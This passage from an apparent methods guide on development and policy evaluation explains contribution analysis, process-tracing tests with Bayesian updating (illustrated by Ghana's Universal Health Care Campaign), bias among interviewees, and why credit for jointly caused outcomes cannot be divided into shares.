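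Suppose instead that the minister had needed both reports, one to convince her that lead paint was dangerous and the other to convince her that voters cared. Both reports would then belong to one package, and if either campaign had been missing, there would have been no ban. An evaluator could still write that the doctors' campaign contributed to the ban.

| Situation | Was the intervention a contributory cause? | Would the outcome have happened without it? |
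|---|---|---|
| One foundation pays for the well and no other would have | Yes | No |
| A second foundation was ready to pay | Yes | Yes |
| The minister needed both reports | Yes | No |
| Either report would have persuaded her | Yes | Yes |

A contribution claim can therefore be true whether or not the money was needed. A funder who wants to know whether it was needed has to ask that separately, and the evaluator has to investigate the third premise.

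Mayne's wording makes this easy to overlook. He held that a contributory cause can still be described as "making a difference", in the sense that it was a necessary part of the package. In this sense, the first foundation made a difference to a village that would have had the same well on the same day without its grant. Few people outside evaluation would understand the phrase that way, and "helped to bring about" would be less misleading.

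### Is the standard too easy?

The house could not have burned without oxygen. If we add oxygen to the rule, it belongs in both brackets, because neither is sufficient for the fire without it. Oxygen is therefore a contributory cause of the fire, and a parliament is likewise a contributory cause of every law it passes. Critics can fairly ask how much an evaluator learns about a grant by showing that it is a contributory cause, since oxygen and parliaments meet the same definition.

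However, a counterfactual test would also count oxygen as a cause, since there would have been no fire without it. Because every package needs oxygen, it satisfies the third premise more securely than the short circuit does. Anyone who rejects contributory causes because they include background conditions would have to reject ordinary counterfactual effects too. Neither standard provides a way to select the causes worth mentioning.

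Mayne's 2012 brief distinguishes the cause that triggers an outcome from the sustaining and enabling causes that support it. But Befani gives an example in which the trigger seems to change with the observer. If someone lights a cigarette near flammable gas and starts a fire, they will blame the gas at home, where they have often smoked safely, but the cigarette at a petrol station, where there are always fumes. Historians disagree in the same way about the First World War. An expert on assassinations may say that the murder of the Archduke of Austria caused it, while an expert on political instability may point to the instability.

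The evaluator Rick Davies, commenting on Mayne's brief, doubted that anyone could reliably tell the three kinds apart. Even if they could, the distinction would be of limited use, because much aid and advocacy is meant to create the conditions for later change. Training and years of research rarely trigger anything, so an evaluation that counted only triggers would miss them. Befani also warns that crediting the whole effect to the last cause to occur exaggerates its power.

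Another suggestion is to look for factors that could easily have been different. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, ask why people name the lightning as the cause of a forest fire and not the oxygen or the dry weather. In their theory, people imagine other ways things could have gone, and a night without lightning is easier to imagine than a forest without air.

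In *Sufficient Causes*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019) quantifies a related idea with the *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that adding a factor would produce the outcome where both are missing. Suppose nearly every room contains oxygen, and somebody is striking a match in one room in a thousand. Striking a match in a room with no fire will then nearly always produce a flame. Letting oxygen into an airless room will produce one only if somebody there is striking a match, which happens about one time in a thousand. By this measure, a grant would score highly wherever everything needed except money was usually in place.

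This suggestion rules out oxygen as a cause and explains why nobody lists the existence of a parliament among the causes of a law, but it excludes little else. The landowner could have refused, the drillers could have been busy and the foundation could have turned the village down, so all three remain on the list. For a single law or reform, evaluators also lack the repeated cases needed to estimate Pearl's probability.

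A more practical reply is that an evaluation should concentrate on causes its user can change. Befani observes that people tend to do this anyway. A driver who tries a new route home and is hit by a drunk driver will probably resolve to take the old road next time, rather than think first of stricter drink-driving laws. A legislator looking at the same crash might start with the law. Likewise, a foundation can change its grants but not the oxygen supply, so it commissions an evaluation of its grants.

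This is the best of the three replies because it explains why the evaluator asks about the grant. But it also makes the third premise harder to avoid. A foundation can decide whether to pay, and the consequences of that decision depend on who else would have paid. If usefulness to the decision-maker justifies leaving out oxygen, it also justifies investigating the backup funder.

Davies worried more about the evidence than about background conditions. Mayne accepted that evaluators can rarely show strict necessity or sufficiency, so he let them argue that a package was "likely" sufficient and its parts "likely" necessary. Davies thought this relaxed the standard for contribution claims, "perhaps way too much". He also quoted the evaluator Michael Patton, who feared that contribution might become such a weak criterion that "a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely".

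A calculation supports Davies. If a theory of change has five links and an evaluator is 80 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, assuming the doubts are independent. The contribution claim is then more likely to be false than true, even though each link is likely to hold.

The problem Patton fears is real but avoidable. The standard is low when the evaluator only has to claim that the intervention contributed somehow. It is much harder to meet when the evaluator has to explain how, because any step in the explanation may turn out not to have happened. The claim about the European citizens' debates, for example, failed because it depended on media coverage that never came.

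### Mayne's four accounts of causation

Mayne's 2012 definition fits poorly with his 2011 statement, quoted by Nielsen and Lemire, that contribution analysis "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument". He reasoned that in a complex setting nobody can isolate an intervention from its surroundings, either in practice or in theory. Yet to judge that a grant was a necessary part of a package, an evaluator has to consider what the rest of the package would have done without it.

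Palenberg (2023), in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*, traces how Mayne's views developed and sets out four accounts of causation that are relevant to the method. On a counterfactual account, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. A generative account explains the effect by the process through which the cause produced it. On Mackie's INUS account, a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. On a probabilistic account, a cause raises the chance of its effect.

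Palenberg found that Mayne had built the INUS condition and probabilistic elements into contribution analysis, and that Mayne's thinking changed on whether it could, and should, also address counterfactual questions. According to Nielsen and Lemire, Palenberg treats generative causation as central to the method. Mayne was less sure of this in a text published after his death, where he wrote that he had always found discussions of mechanisms "confusing" and preferred to think in causal packages.

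The 2011 statement and the 2012 definition can be reconciled if we read the statement narrowly. Mayne was right in two respects to say that contribution analysis makes no counterfactual-based argument. The method needs no control group or numerical estimate of the counterfactual, and a contribution claim does not imply that the outcome would have been absent without the intervention, because that conclusion requires the third premise.

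The statement is wrong if read more broadly. Mackie's theory can sometimes avoid counterfactuals by relying on regularities. For example, we know that flammable material does not ignite by itself because we have seen many piles of newspaper that didn't. But we have no comparable set of observations of ministers who received only one of two reports on lead paint. For a one-off decision, the evaluator has to use whatever general knowledge is available to judge what this minister would have done with one report missing. That is a counterfactual judgement, even if it is only about the package.

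The four accounts are harder to combine as theories of what causation is. The paper *Reductive INUS theory* groups INUS theories with counterfactual and probabilistic ones because none of them treats causation as a power that one thing exerts over another. It contrasts them with theories that do, and some generative accounts come close to those. Evaluators don't have to settle this dispute. They can use evidence of a process to show that a package was at work, and probabilities to express their confidence in that finding. Palenberg likewise concludes that contribution analysis can flexibly combine elements of different accounts.

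The flexibility becomes a problem when the accounts conflict, as they do for the well with a backup funder. The first foundation's money paid the drillers who dug the well, so the grant was a cause on a generative account, and it also meets the INUS condition. It was not a cause on a simple counterfactual account, because the well would have been dug anyway, or on a simple probabilistic account, because the second foundation's commitment had already made the well certain. An evaluator who traces the money to the well has good evidence for the first two verdicts, but would be wrong to report it as evidence that the village needed the grant.

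## Testing a contribution claim against rival explanations

The attainment gap at City College Norwich closed after the college appointed a tutorial supervisor. We would expect this if the tutorials helped, but also if the college relaxed its deadlines and exams during the pandemic. The closing gap fits both explanations about equally well, so it gives little reason to prefer either, however carefully the college measured it.

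Other findings could separate the two explanations. If students with learning difficulties who never saw the supervisor caught up just as far, the pandemic would be the better explanation. If only those who went to tutorials caught up, the tutorials would be the better explanation, unless those students were also the most determined.

Under Mayne's method, evaluators must consider rival explanations but decide for themselves how to test them. The British evaluation consultancy Itad (2018) observed that contribution analyses sometimes fail to establish how strong the causal links are or how much other factors mattered. It cited Schmitt and Beach's complaint that evaluators reduce the causal process to a list of assumptions and seldom study them. To remedy this, Befani and Mayne proposed in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that evaluators use contribution analysis to supply the theory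 of change and test it with process tracing, a method political scientists use to explain single events.

### Listing the rivals

An evaluator can only test explanations that somebody has thought of. In 2012 Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal proposed the Relevant Explanation Finder, a framework for listing the other influences and rival explanations that might account for an outcome and grading how much each mattered. The grading helps because few evaluators have time to investigate every rival equally. Nielsen and Lemire report that Biggs and colleagues used a modified version in 2014 and found that it helped them focus their analysis.

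For Norwich, the list might include the library and the relaxed exams. The library would be part of the same causal package as the tutorials, so a high grade for it would not count against the tutorials. A high grade for the relaxed exams would cast doubt on the claim, because they could have closed the gap even if the tutorials did nothing.

The people who run a programme shouldn't draw up this list alone, because an evaluator can't reject a rival explanation that is missing from it. Opponents, journalists and officials with no part in the work may offer explanations that never occurred to the staff. Some explanations are worth checking in nearly every case, such as an election, an economic upturn or a change in how the outcome was measured. Befani notes that a causal inference grows stronger as the evaluator rejects more alternatives, and Michael Patton once evaluated an advocacy campaign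 largely by ruling out other explanations.

### Four tests

The best-known example of these tests in aid evaluation comes from Ghana, where a group of civil society organisations ran the Universal Health Care Campaign. According to Oxfam, which published the evaluation, the organisations wanted free health care for all Ghanaians. They tried to draw attention to the weaknesses of the national health insurance scheme and proposed other ways to fund care, including taxes. The evaluation took place in January 2013 and used process tracing.

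The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) illustrates the method with a simplified chain in which the campaign gets organisations to coordinate their advocacy, the public learns about the problems with health financing and demands free care, and the government, wanting public support, changes its policies. Each link has its own rival explanations. For the first link, the organisations might have been working together before the campaign, or another campaign might have brought them together.

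For each piece of evidence, the evaluator asks how likely it is to turn up if the claim is true and how likely if the claim is false. The evaluator then uses the two answers to sort the evidence into four kinds of test.

A *straw in the wind* is a piece of evidence that is slightly more likely if the claim is true. In Ghana, organisations did more advocacy for free health care, and more kinds of it, after the campaign published a report on the subject. Members of the campaign had attended a presentation about the insurance scheme and questioned its authors. A successful campaign would produce events like these, but so might one that made little difference to how the organisations worked.

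A *hoop test* looks for something that should be there if the claim is true, so the claim must pass to stay in contention. If the campaign taught the organisations to work together, there should have been little coordinated advocacy before it, and the evaluation found little. A long record of earlier joint meetings would have seriously weakened the claim. Passing the test doesn't establish the claim, because another campaign could have started at the same time and led to the coordination. The claim about the European citizens' debates failed a hoop test when the expected media coverage did not appear.

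A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be surprising unless the claim were true, though a true claim may well leave none. One claim in Ghana was that pressure from the campaign had led the National Health Insurance Authority to change how it counted active members. At an international meeting in Geneva, Ghana's delegation said that the campaign's report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". This acknowledgement is more striking because the authority had at first dismissed the report.

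A *doubly decisive* test combines the last two. Suppose the authority had to record in its minutes the true reasons for every change of method. Finding the campaign listed there as a reason would nearly prove the claim, and finding only other reasons would nearly refute it. Evaluators can seldom run such a test.

In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, Befani (2021) repeats nicknames for the smoking-gun and hoop tests. Someone hoping to confirm a claim would "love to see" smoking-gun evidence and would "hate not to see" the evidence a hoop test requires. People in her workshops still tended to confuse the two tests, which helped convince her that evaluators needed the underlying mathematics.

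### Putting numbers on the tests

The mathematics is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a degree of confidence when new evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Here H is the claim and E is the evidence. P(H) is the *prior*, how confident the evaluator was in the claim before looking for the evidence. P(E | H) is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not H) is the chance of finding it if the claim is false. P(H | E) is how confident the evaluator should be in the claim after finding the evidence.

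Suppose an evaluator thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the prior is 0.5, and looks for a smoking gun. The chance of finding it is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. If it turns up, the evaluator's confidence should be

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.225 ≈ 0.89.

If it doesn't turn up, we replace both chances with the chances of *not* finding it, which are 0.6 and 0.95:

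(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.775 ≈ 0.39.

Suppose the evaluator instead runs a hoop test, which the claim has a 0.95 chance of passing if it is true and a 0.6 chance if it is false. Passing raises confidence only from 0.5 to 0.61, but failing lowers it from 0.5 to 0.11. The table adds invented figures for the other two tests.

| Test | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
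|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The ratio of the two chances determines how much a finding should change our confidence in the claim. For the smoking gun, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.05, or 8 to 1. When the evidence is equally likely either way, as with the closing gap in Norwich, the ratio is 1 and our confidence should stay the same.

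The second chance is usually harder to estimate, because "the claim is false" covers every rival explanation. Suppose that before hearing about the Geneva statement we gave a 50 per cent chance to the campaign having caused the revision, 40 per cent to the authority having already planned it, and 10 per cent to foreign donors having demanded it. If the authority had already planned the revision, the delegation would rarely credit the campaign, say 2 per cent of the time. If donors had demanded it, the delegation might find it less embarrassing to thank campaigners than to admit to donor pressure, so we might say 17 per cent. The average of these two figures, weighted 40 to 10, is the 0.05 in the example.

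If we then learn of the statement, the campaign explanation rises to 89 per cent, the donor explanation falls only to about 8 per cent, and the planned revision drops to about 4 per cent. Donor pressure started as by far the less likely rival but is now the main one, so the evaluator should look into it next. An evaluator who had lumped the rivals together would not have noticed that their order had changed.

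A confidence of 0.89 also doesn't mean that the campaign deserves 89 per cent of the credit, or that it had a large effect. We can be nearly certain that a campaign contributed even if its contribution was small. Befani and Mayne say that their procedure increases confidence that an intervention had an impact but does not measure the impact. IIED, a London research institute that has used the method, likewise warns in *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* that the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect.

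### Counting the same evidence twice

Evaluators usually have more than one piece of evidence, and under Bayes' rule they can multiply the ratios when the pieces are independent. Suppose two officials each report that the campaign changed the authority's mind, and each report favours the claim by 8 to 1. Multiplying gives 64 to 1, which raises a starting probability of 0.5 to about 0.98.

But if the second official was not involved and is repeating what the first one told him, he would say the same thing whether or not it was true. His report then has a ratio of 1, so confidence should stay at 0.89. For each further piece of evidence, the evaluator has to ask how likely it was *given the evidence already in hand*. If the second official had some knowledge of his own, then once the first had spoken, his agreement might be 90 per cent likely if the claim was true and 75 per cent likely if it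 was false. That ratio of 1.2 raises confidence only to about 0.91.

The same error can make several weak pieces of evidence look strong. Five independent straws with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6 to 1, nearly as high as the smoking gun's. If all five come from the same campaign newsletter, together they may be little stronger than one. The Centre for Development Impact points out that the two straws from Ghana are stronger evidence together than alone. That is probably right, but neither is direct evidence that the campaign improved the organisations' ability to work together, and both might reflect a general rise in interest in health financing.

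Large evaluations are more exposed to this problem. CARE International's *Avoiding the data trap blog 3* describes an evaluation with 14 components and 61 items of evidence, and sensibly recommends identifying the most powerful items first to save time. If 61 items each favoured a single claim by only 1.1 to 1, multiplying those ratios would give odds of more than 300 to 1, but a slight bias shared by all the sources could account for the entire result.

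### What the Geneva statement establishes

The evaluation in Ghana originally used Oxfam's own variant of process tracing rather than the four tests. Oxfam's draft protocol, *Process Tracing*, describes this variant, which ends with the evaluator giving the campaign a "contribution score" for each outcome. Befani believes the evaluation was the first to use process tracing on development work. Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce, who had carried out the evaluation, later reworked it using Bayes' rule. Their 2017 article uses the campaign to demonstrate a way of making qualitative findings more credible, and Davies recommended it in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*.

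The Geneva statement is the most persuasive evidence from the case because the authority, which had first rejected Oxfam's report, gave a fairly specific account of its own reasons when it later said that the report had prompted it to revise its membership figures. The authority had estimated that the scheme covered 53 to 60 per cent of the population. In 2011 Oxfam reported that only 18 per cent were registered, and the authority cut its own figure for 2010 to 33 per cent.

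Some doubt remains, because delegates at an international meeting on health care have reasons to be polite about health campaigners and risk little by being seen to listen. If we put the chance that they would have made such a statement without being influenced at 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent, our confidence in the claim after hearing the statement falls from 0.89 to 0.67. A hoop test on timing would help. If internal papers showed that the authority had settled on the new method before the report came out, the claim would be seriously weakened despite the statement.

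It also matters when the evaluator decided that the statement was a smoking gun. The Centre for Development Impact recommends specifying tests before collecting data, but accepts that evaluators can't always know in advance what to look for, and its own examples apply the labels to evidence already gathered. Labelling evidence after finding it makes it look stronger than it is. Suppose there are twenty places where a striking quotation might turn up, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing one by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An evaluator who searches all twenty but reports the quotation they found as if they had looked in only one place will greatly exaggerate its value.

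Even if we accept the statement in full, it supports only the narrow claim that the campaign changed how the authority counted its members. Free health care for everybody is several links further along the causal chain. We also can't tell from the statement whether the authority would have revised its figures a year later anyway, which we would need to know to estimate the campaign's counterfactual effect.

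An evaluator can also wrongly reject a contribution claim because the evidence for one link fails. The campaign may still have contributed by another route. For example, ministers might have read the report themselves and changed their policy without public pressure. The evaluator could then reject the original theory of change, but would have to write down and test the new route before claiming or denying a contribution.

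### Are the probabilities worth stating?

The 0.05 in the example is a judgement, because nobody has counted how often Ghanaian delegations thank campaigners who had no influence on them. The prior is a judgement too. A sceptic can reasonably object that an evaluator who reports a confidence of 0.89 has put guesses through a formula and produced something that looks like a measurement. The Centre for Development Impact acknowledges that evidence one researcher treats as a straw in the wind may be a smoking gun to another.

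The usual reply is that evaluators make these judgements anyway. When the Norwich team wrote that there was "strong evidence" for their claim, they must have believed that their findings would have been less likely without a real contribution, but they did not say how much less likely. If evaluators give numbers, a reader can identify the one they dispute and work out whether it matters.

The prior matters a good deal in our example. With everything else the same, a prior of 0.2 would give a result of 0.67, and a prior of 0.8 would give 0.97. If we let the prior vary from 0.3 to 0.7, and the chance of an empty compliment from 0.02 to 0.2, the result varies from 0.46 to 0.98. Those input ranges do not seem too wide for a one-off event in a country that the reader may never have visited. An honest evaluator would therefore report something like "probably true, unless delegations often give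 such credit out of courtesy". The calculation is still useful because it shows which fact to check. An evaluator could, for instance, read the delegation's other statements to see how freely it thanked people.

Several evaluators have looked for a compromise. Befani lets users describe their confidence in words such as "highly confident" or "practically certain", each tied to a range of probabilities, and leaves the arithmetic to a specialist. This makes the method easier to use, though choosing the words still takes judgement. The Centre for Development Impact's *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, which compares three versions of process tracing used in aid work, recommends a "middle path" in which evaluators use the tests and written criteria for judging the evidence but skip the formal updating.

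The middle approach seems right for most evidence, and the formula is worth using for the one or two findings that a conclusion depends on. Few evaluators have the training to do much more. Befani warns commissioners that the method takes time to learn and that experienced people are hard to find, although she thinks it needs no more resources than an ordinary case study. Raimondo, an evaluator at the World Bank, describes using it to study citizen engagement within a cash transfer programme, under the usual limits of time, money and politics.

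### How much a causal chain can prove

Suppose an evaluator knew exactly how often each step in a theory of change leads to the next, instead of guessing these probabilities, and confirmed every step in a particular case. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) proved in *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators* that the evaluator usually still could not be nearly sure that the intervention caused the outcome.

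In their example, a perfect trial shows that a medicine raises the proportion of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. What is the chance that she is healthy *because* of it? The trial is consistent with at least two answers:

- The medicine might make one third of children healthy and change nothing for the rest, of whom half would be healthy anyway and half would be sick anyway. Two thirds of treated children are then healthy, but only half of those owe it to the medicine, so the chance for Ann is 0.5.
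- The medicine might make two thirds of children healthy and make the other third sick. Every healthy child who took it then owes their health to it, so the chance for Ann is 1.

No trial of this kind, however large, can tell us which is right, because nobody observes the same child both with and without the medicine. The most we can say is that the chance lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. When an exposure raises the chance of an outcome, the lower bound is

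(P₁ − P₀) / P₁,

where P₁ is the chance of the outcome with the exposure and P₀ the chance without it. For Ann, this is (2/3 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5.

Now suppose the medicine works through a chain of steps, and we observe each step happening in Ann's case. Evaluators do the same when they check a theory of change. Dawid and colleagues show that even if the chain has infinitely many identical steps, and every one turns out as expected, the lower bound rises only from 0.5 to 0.58.

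The reason is that each extra step we observe supports one link but also adds another place where the chain might have been broken. With five identical steps, each needs an average effect of about 0.8 to give the overall effect of one third, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. If we then see a step happen, the chance that the previous step caused it is at least 0.89. But Ann's health is due to the medicine only if all five links were causal, and the chance of that is at least 0.89⁵, or about 0.56.

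Some chains support a stronger conclusion. Suppose that Ann could have obtained the medicine only by prescription, and that taking it cures any child who would otherwise be sick. If we know that she took it, the chance that the prescription caused her recovery is exactly two thirds. No positive evidence along any chain can guarantee a higher chance in her case. In general, the highest possible lower bound on this chance is 1 − P₀, the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure. So if an outcome happens more than half the time anyway, evidence that the steps occurred cannot force a sceptic to accept that the exposure was probably responsible.

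Evidence that a step in the causal chain did not happen can be much stronger than evidence that it did. If the medicine works only when swallowed and Ann never opened the bottle, the prescription did not cause her recovery. Observing the steps in a chain can therefore provide a hoop test, which can rule out a causal claim, but not a smoking gun, which would confirm it.

The proof assumes a single chain with no side routes, no hidden factors affecting several steps, and outcomes that either happen or don't. Dawid and colleagues chose these conditions because they are close to ideal. Someone evaluating a campaign for a new law faces much worse conditions, because no trial has tested any of the steps and there are usually several routes from the campaign to the vote.

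They also define causation in Ann's case counterfactually, so the result is about whether the outcome depended on the exposure. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for a modest contribution claim, such as that a grant helped pay for a village well, than for a claim that the well would not have been built without the grant.

It also doesn't rule out all smoking guns. The Geneva statement was testimony about why the authority revised the figures, not a step in the chain that led to the revision. Such testimony can be strong evidence if we have good reason to trust it, which again requires judging how often people say such things when they aren't true.

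The result suggests that finding out *when* an intervention works can help an evaluator more than confirming further steps. If Ann had an illness from which no child recovers untreated, we would know that her recovery was due to the medicine without checking any steps. An evaluator of a policy campaign might study whether the same government had ever made a similar change without pressure. Where the steps are alike and there is time to check only one, Dawid and colleagues show that it should be the middle one, because the steps near either end are easier to guess from what we already know.

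### Interested informants and evaluators

Most evidence in a contribution analysis comes from people, and many of them have an interest in the answer. Campaign staff want their work to have mattered, grantees want another grant, and villagers may think that praise will bring the programme back. Officials may overstate or understate a campaign's influence, since some like to appear responsive and others will not admit that lobbying swayed them. White and Phillips argued in 2012 that small-n methods need to take such biases more seriously, because these methods rely heavily on interviews and on the evaluator's interpretation of them.

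Bayes' rule shows how much a witness's interest can affect the weight of their testimony. Suppose a campaign director would credit her campaign 95 per cent of the time if it had contributed and 90 per cent of the time if it had not. If she credits it, our confidence that it contributed rises from 0.5 to 0.51. An official who had opposed the campaign might credit it 30 per cent of the time if it had contributed and 2 per cent if it had not. If he credits it, our confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.94. He usually won't, but one interview in which he does is stronger evidence than many interviews with the campaign's supporters.

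The evaluator may also have an interest in the result, because an organisation that pays for an evaluation of its own work can choose whether to hire the same firm again. Even without such pressure, people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) describes several ways evaluators fall into this confirmation bias and into conservatism, which means changing one's mind too little when good evidence arrives. Writing out the probabilities does not prevent either bias. An evaluator who wants a positive result can still assign a low probability to finding the evidence if the claim is false.

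It is harder to bias the test in the programme's favour when the evaluator writes down the tests, and what would count as failing them, before the interviews begin. It also helps if someone who hasn't seen the evidence assigns the probabilities, or if an outsider argues for each rival explanation as hard as the staff argue for the programme. A funder can have a third party choose the evaluator and commit in advance to publishing the result. These steps are all inexpensive compared with the fieldwork, though a funder that wants a favourable result may be reluctant to commit to publication.

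Access to documents is a harder problem, because the minutes or emails that could settle a claim about a policy decision are often confidential. Befani recalls that an early user of the method helped her see the risks of asking for such material, and she advises evaluators to take particular care to build trust with the people who hold it. But an evaluator who depends on that trust may become reluctant to report unwelcome findings.

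Another remedy is to avoid telling interviewees whose programme is being studied. The Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP), developed by researchers at the University of Bath, takes this approach. Interviewers ask people how some part of their lives, such as their income or what they eat, has changed over the past few years and what they think caused the changes. The interviewers do not mention the programme, and where possible they do not know which organisation commissioned the study. An analyst who knows the theory of change then sorts the answers into those in which people credit the programme by name, those in which they describe what it was meant to do without naming it, and those in which they give another cause, such as a good harvest or a relative's new job.

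The blinding makes an unprompted mention much more informative. If an interviewer asks farmers whether a training course helped them, many will politely say yes. If she asks only why their harvests have improved, farmers who did not benefit from the course have little reason to bring it up. The interviews also produce rival explanations the evaluator may never have considered. Not mentioning the course is weaker evidence, because people forget what helped them or may never have known. A farmer can thank a trader for better seed without knowing that an aid programme persuaded the trader to stock it.

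Blinding is harder in advocacy. Perhaps six people influenced a minister's decision, and all of them know which groups lobbied her and can probably guess who is paying for the interview. An evaluator can still ask an official to recount how the decision came about and name the campaign only at the end. If the official described the whole decision without mentioning the campaign, any credit they then politely give it should carry little weight.

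## Why evaluators seldom give shares of an outcome

A good contribution analysis can give us fair confidence that an intervention helped, and show how. Many funders then ask what percentage of the result was theirs. The records of the vaccination campaign weren't enough to work out a percentage, but they also left a lot unknown, such as how many children the clinics would have reached without the ministry. Even with complete information, an evaluator often could not work out the shares.

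### One hundred jobs

Suppose a town has two programmes for small firms. Programme A trains the owners and programme B lends them money. We know from trials in many similar towns exactly what each combination achieves. With neither programme, the firms create no new jobs. A alone leads to 20 new jobs, B alone leads to 30, and both together lead to 100.

A town with two programmes, A and B, has 100 jobs. Without A it would have 30, so the counterfactual effect of A is 70 jobs. Without B it would have 20, so the effect of B is 80. The two effects add up to 150 jobs, although the town has only 100.

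Both figures are correct, and they look contradictory only if we read them as shares. Most of the jobs depend on the training and most depend on the loans, because many depend on both. An owner who has learned to plan an expansion can do little without money, and a loan is of limited use to an owner with no plan.

We could try to avoid the overlap by starting from what each programme achieves alone. That gives 20 jobs to A and 30 to B, and leaves 50 that exist only because the town had both. If A came first, it gets 20 and B gets the other 80, but if B came first, it gets 30 and A gets 70. A's share can therefore be anything from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on how we divide the joint 50, even though we know everything about what the programmes do. Rules such as the Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the programmes could have arrived, give shares that add up to the total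 (here 45 and 55 jobs), but only by choosing a convention for splitting the joint part.

Sometimes the programmes' separate effects add up to the total. If A trains firms in the north of the town, B lends to different firms in the south, and the two groups don't affect each other, then A might create 40 jobs and B 60 whether or not the other programme exists. The only correct figure for A's share is then 40 per cent. Programmes can also duplicate each other, as with the backup funder, and then their separate effects add up to less than the total.

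| How the programmes relate | A alone | B alone | Both | Lost without A | Lost without B | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They work separately | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| They help each other | 20 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| They duplicate each other | 80 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The same thing happens in medicine, where Rothman and Greenland call it interaction between component causes. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that can cause severe brain damage in children who eat a normal diet, but a special diet started soon after birth largely prevents the damage. We can therefore attribute nearly all of the damage to the genes and nearly all of it to the diet, so asking whether the genes caused 60 per cent of it is pointless.

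In Mayne's account, an outcome is produced by a causal package, a set of factors that work together. If any necessary factor were missing, the package would not produce the outcome. The effect of each necessary factor is therefore normally the whole outcome, minus anything another package would have produced without it.

Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, describe a real case of this kind. CDC, as it was then called, is a development finance institution owned by the British government. It invests in poorer countries and tries to attract private investors to the same deals. Some of them will invest only if another public lender joins CDC. Ton and colleagues see two logical answers to what CDC achieved in such a deal. CDC and the other lender could each claim all the private money, because there would have been none without them,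 or neither could claim any, because neither would have raised anything without the other.

These seem to be answers to two different questions. The full amount is what would have been lost if CDC had withdrawn and its partner had stayed, and zero is what CDC would have raised alone. For the training programme in our town, the corresponding figures are 70 and 20. An evaluator who asks about the counterfactual effect normally means the amount that would have been lost, so CDC and its partner can each claim the full amount. But adding their claims together counts the same investment twice.

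### Which cause mattered most?

Commissioners who accept that they can't get a percentage may still want to know whether their programme mattered more than the others. Mayne often replied to such requests by suggesting a different question, but Nielsen and Lemire report that he also recognised commissioners would keep asking "how much". His own method raised the issue too, because his fourth condition for inferring a contribution requires evaluators to recognise the relative contribution of any other factor that mattered.

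In a 2019 paper, Mayne argued that the question of causal factors' relative importance probably has no quantitative answer. He said evaluators should instead word the question carefully, choose which factors to compare, and define "importance". He listed four plausible meanings: how much influence people think a factor had, what role it played, how much money went into it, and how far it removed the constraints on change.

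We can apply these to the town with the 100 jobs. Suppose that, besides the training and the loans, the town council had scrapped a rule that made firms buy an expensive licence before hiring a sixth worker. The training cost $200,000, the loan fund cost $900,000 after repayments, and changing the rule cost $10,000 in staff time.

Suppose an evaluator measures perceived influence by asking fifty owners what helped them most. Thirty name the training because they saw the trainer every week, fifteen name the loans, and five name the rule change, which most of the others have forgotten.

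*Role played.* Firms began hiring when the loans arrived, so the loans were the trigger. The rule change made hiring possible, and the training helped firms keep the workers they hired. To rank the three, we have to decide which role counts most. We could, for example, put the trigger first, then whatever made the change possible, then whatever sustained it.

*Funds spent.* The loans come first, the training second and the rule change a distant third.

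In a baseline survey, forty of the fifty owners said the licence kept them from expanding. Twenty-five said they couldn't borrow, and ten said they didn't know how to manage a larger firm. The rule change therefore removed the most common obstacle.

| Meaning of "importance" | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived influence | Training | Loans | Rule change |
| Role played | Loans | Rule change | Training |
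| Funds spent | Loans | Training | Rule change |
| Constraints on change | Rule change | Loans | Training |

Each of the three factors comes first at least once, and each except the loans comes last at least once. An evaluator who reported only that "the training was the most important factor" would be right about one survey question, but a reader would probably take it as a claim about what created the jobs.

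The ranking also depends on which factors we choose to list. Suppose five lenders each put $180,000 into the loan fund. If we list the lenders separately, the training moves into first place for funds spent, although the spending hasn't changed.

These four readings are not equally useful. Spending is easy to measure, but ranking by it rewards a programme for being expensive. Ranking by perceptions favours what people can see over a quiet change in the rules. The constraints reading seems the most helpful for planning, though it goes out of date once somebody removes the constraint. The licence, for example, was the main obstacle last year, but trying to abolish it again would achieve nothing. None of the readings measures how many jobs the town would have lost without each factor.

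Some philosophers have reached a similar position on causation in general. Baron, Beebee and colleagues, in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?*, accept that people who ask for degrees of causation often have a legitimate need for something that comes in degrees, but argue that it need not be causation. The features that various theories use to measure degrees of causation are real, so we can refer to them directly. In our town, this would mean reporting the cost, the survey answers or the number of jobs that would be lost without a programme, each under its own name, without calling any of them the programme's degree of causation.

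### Estimating the size of an effect

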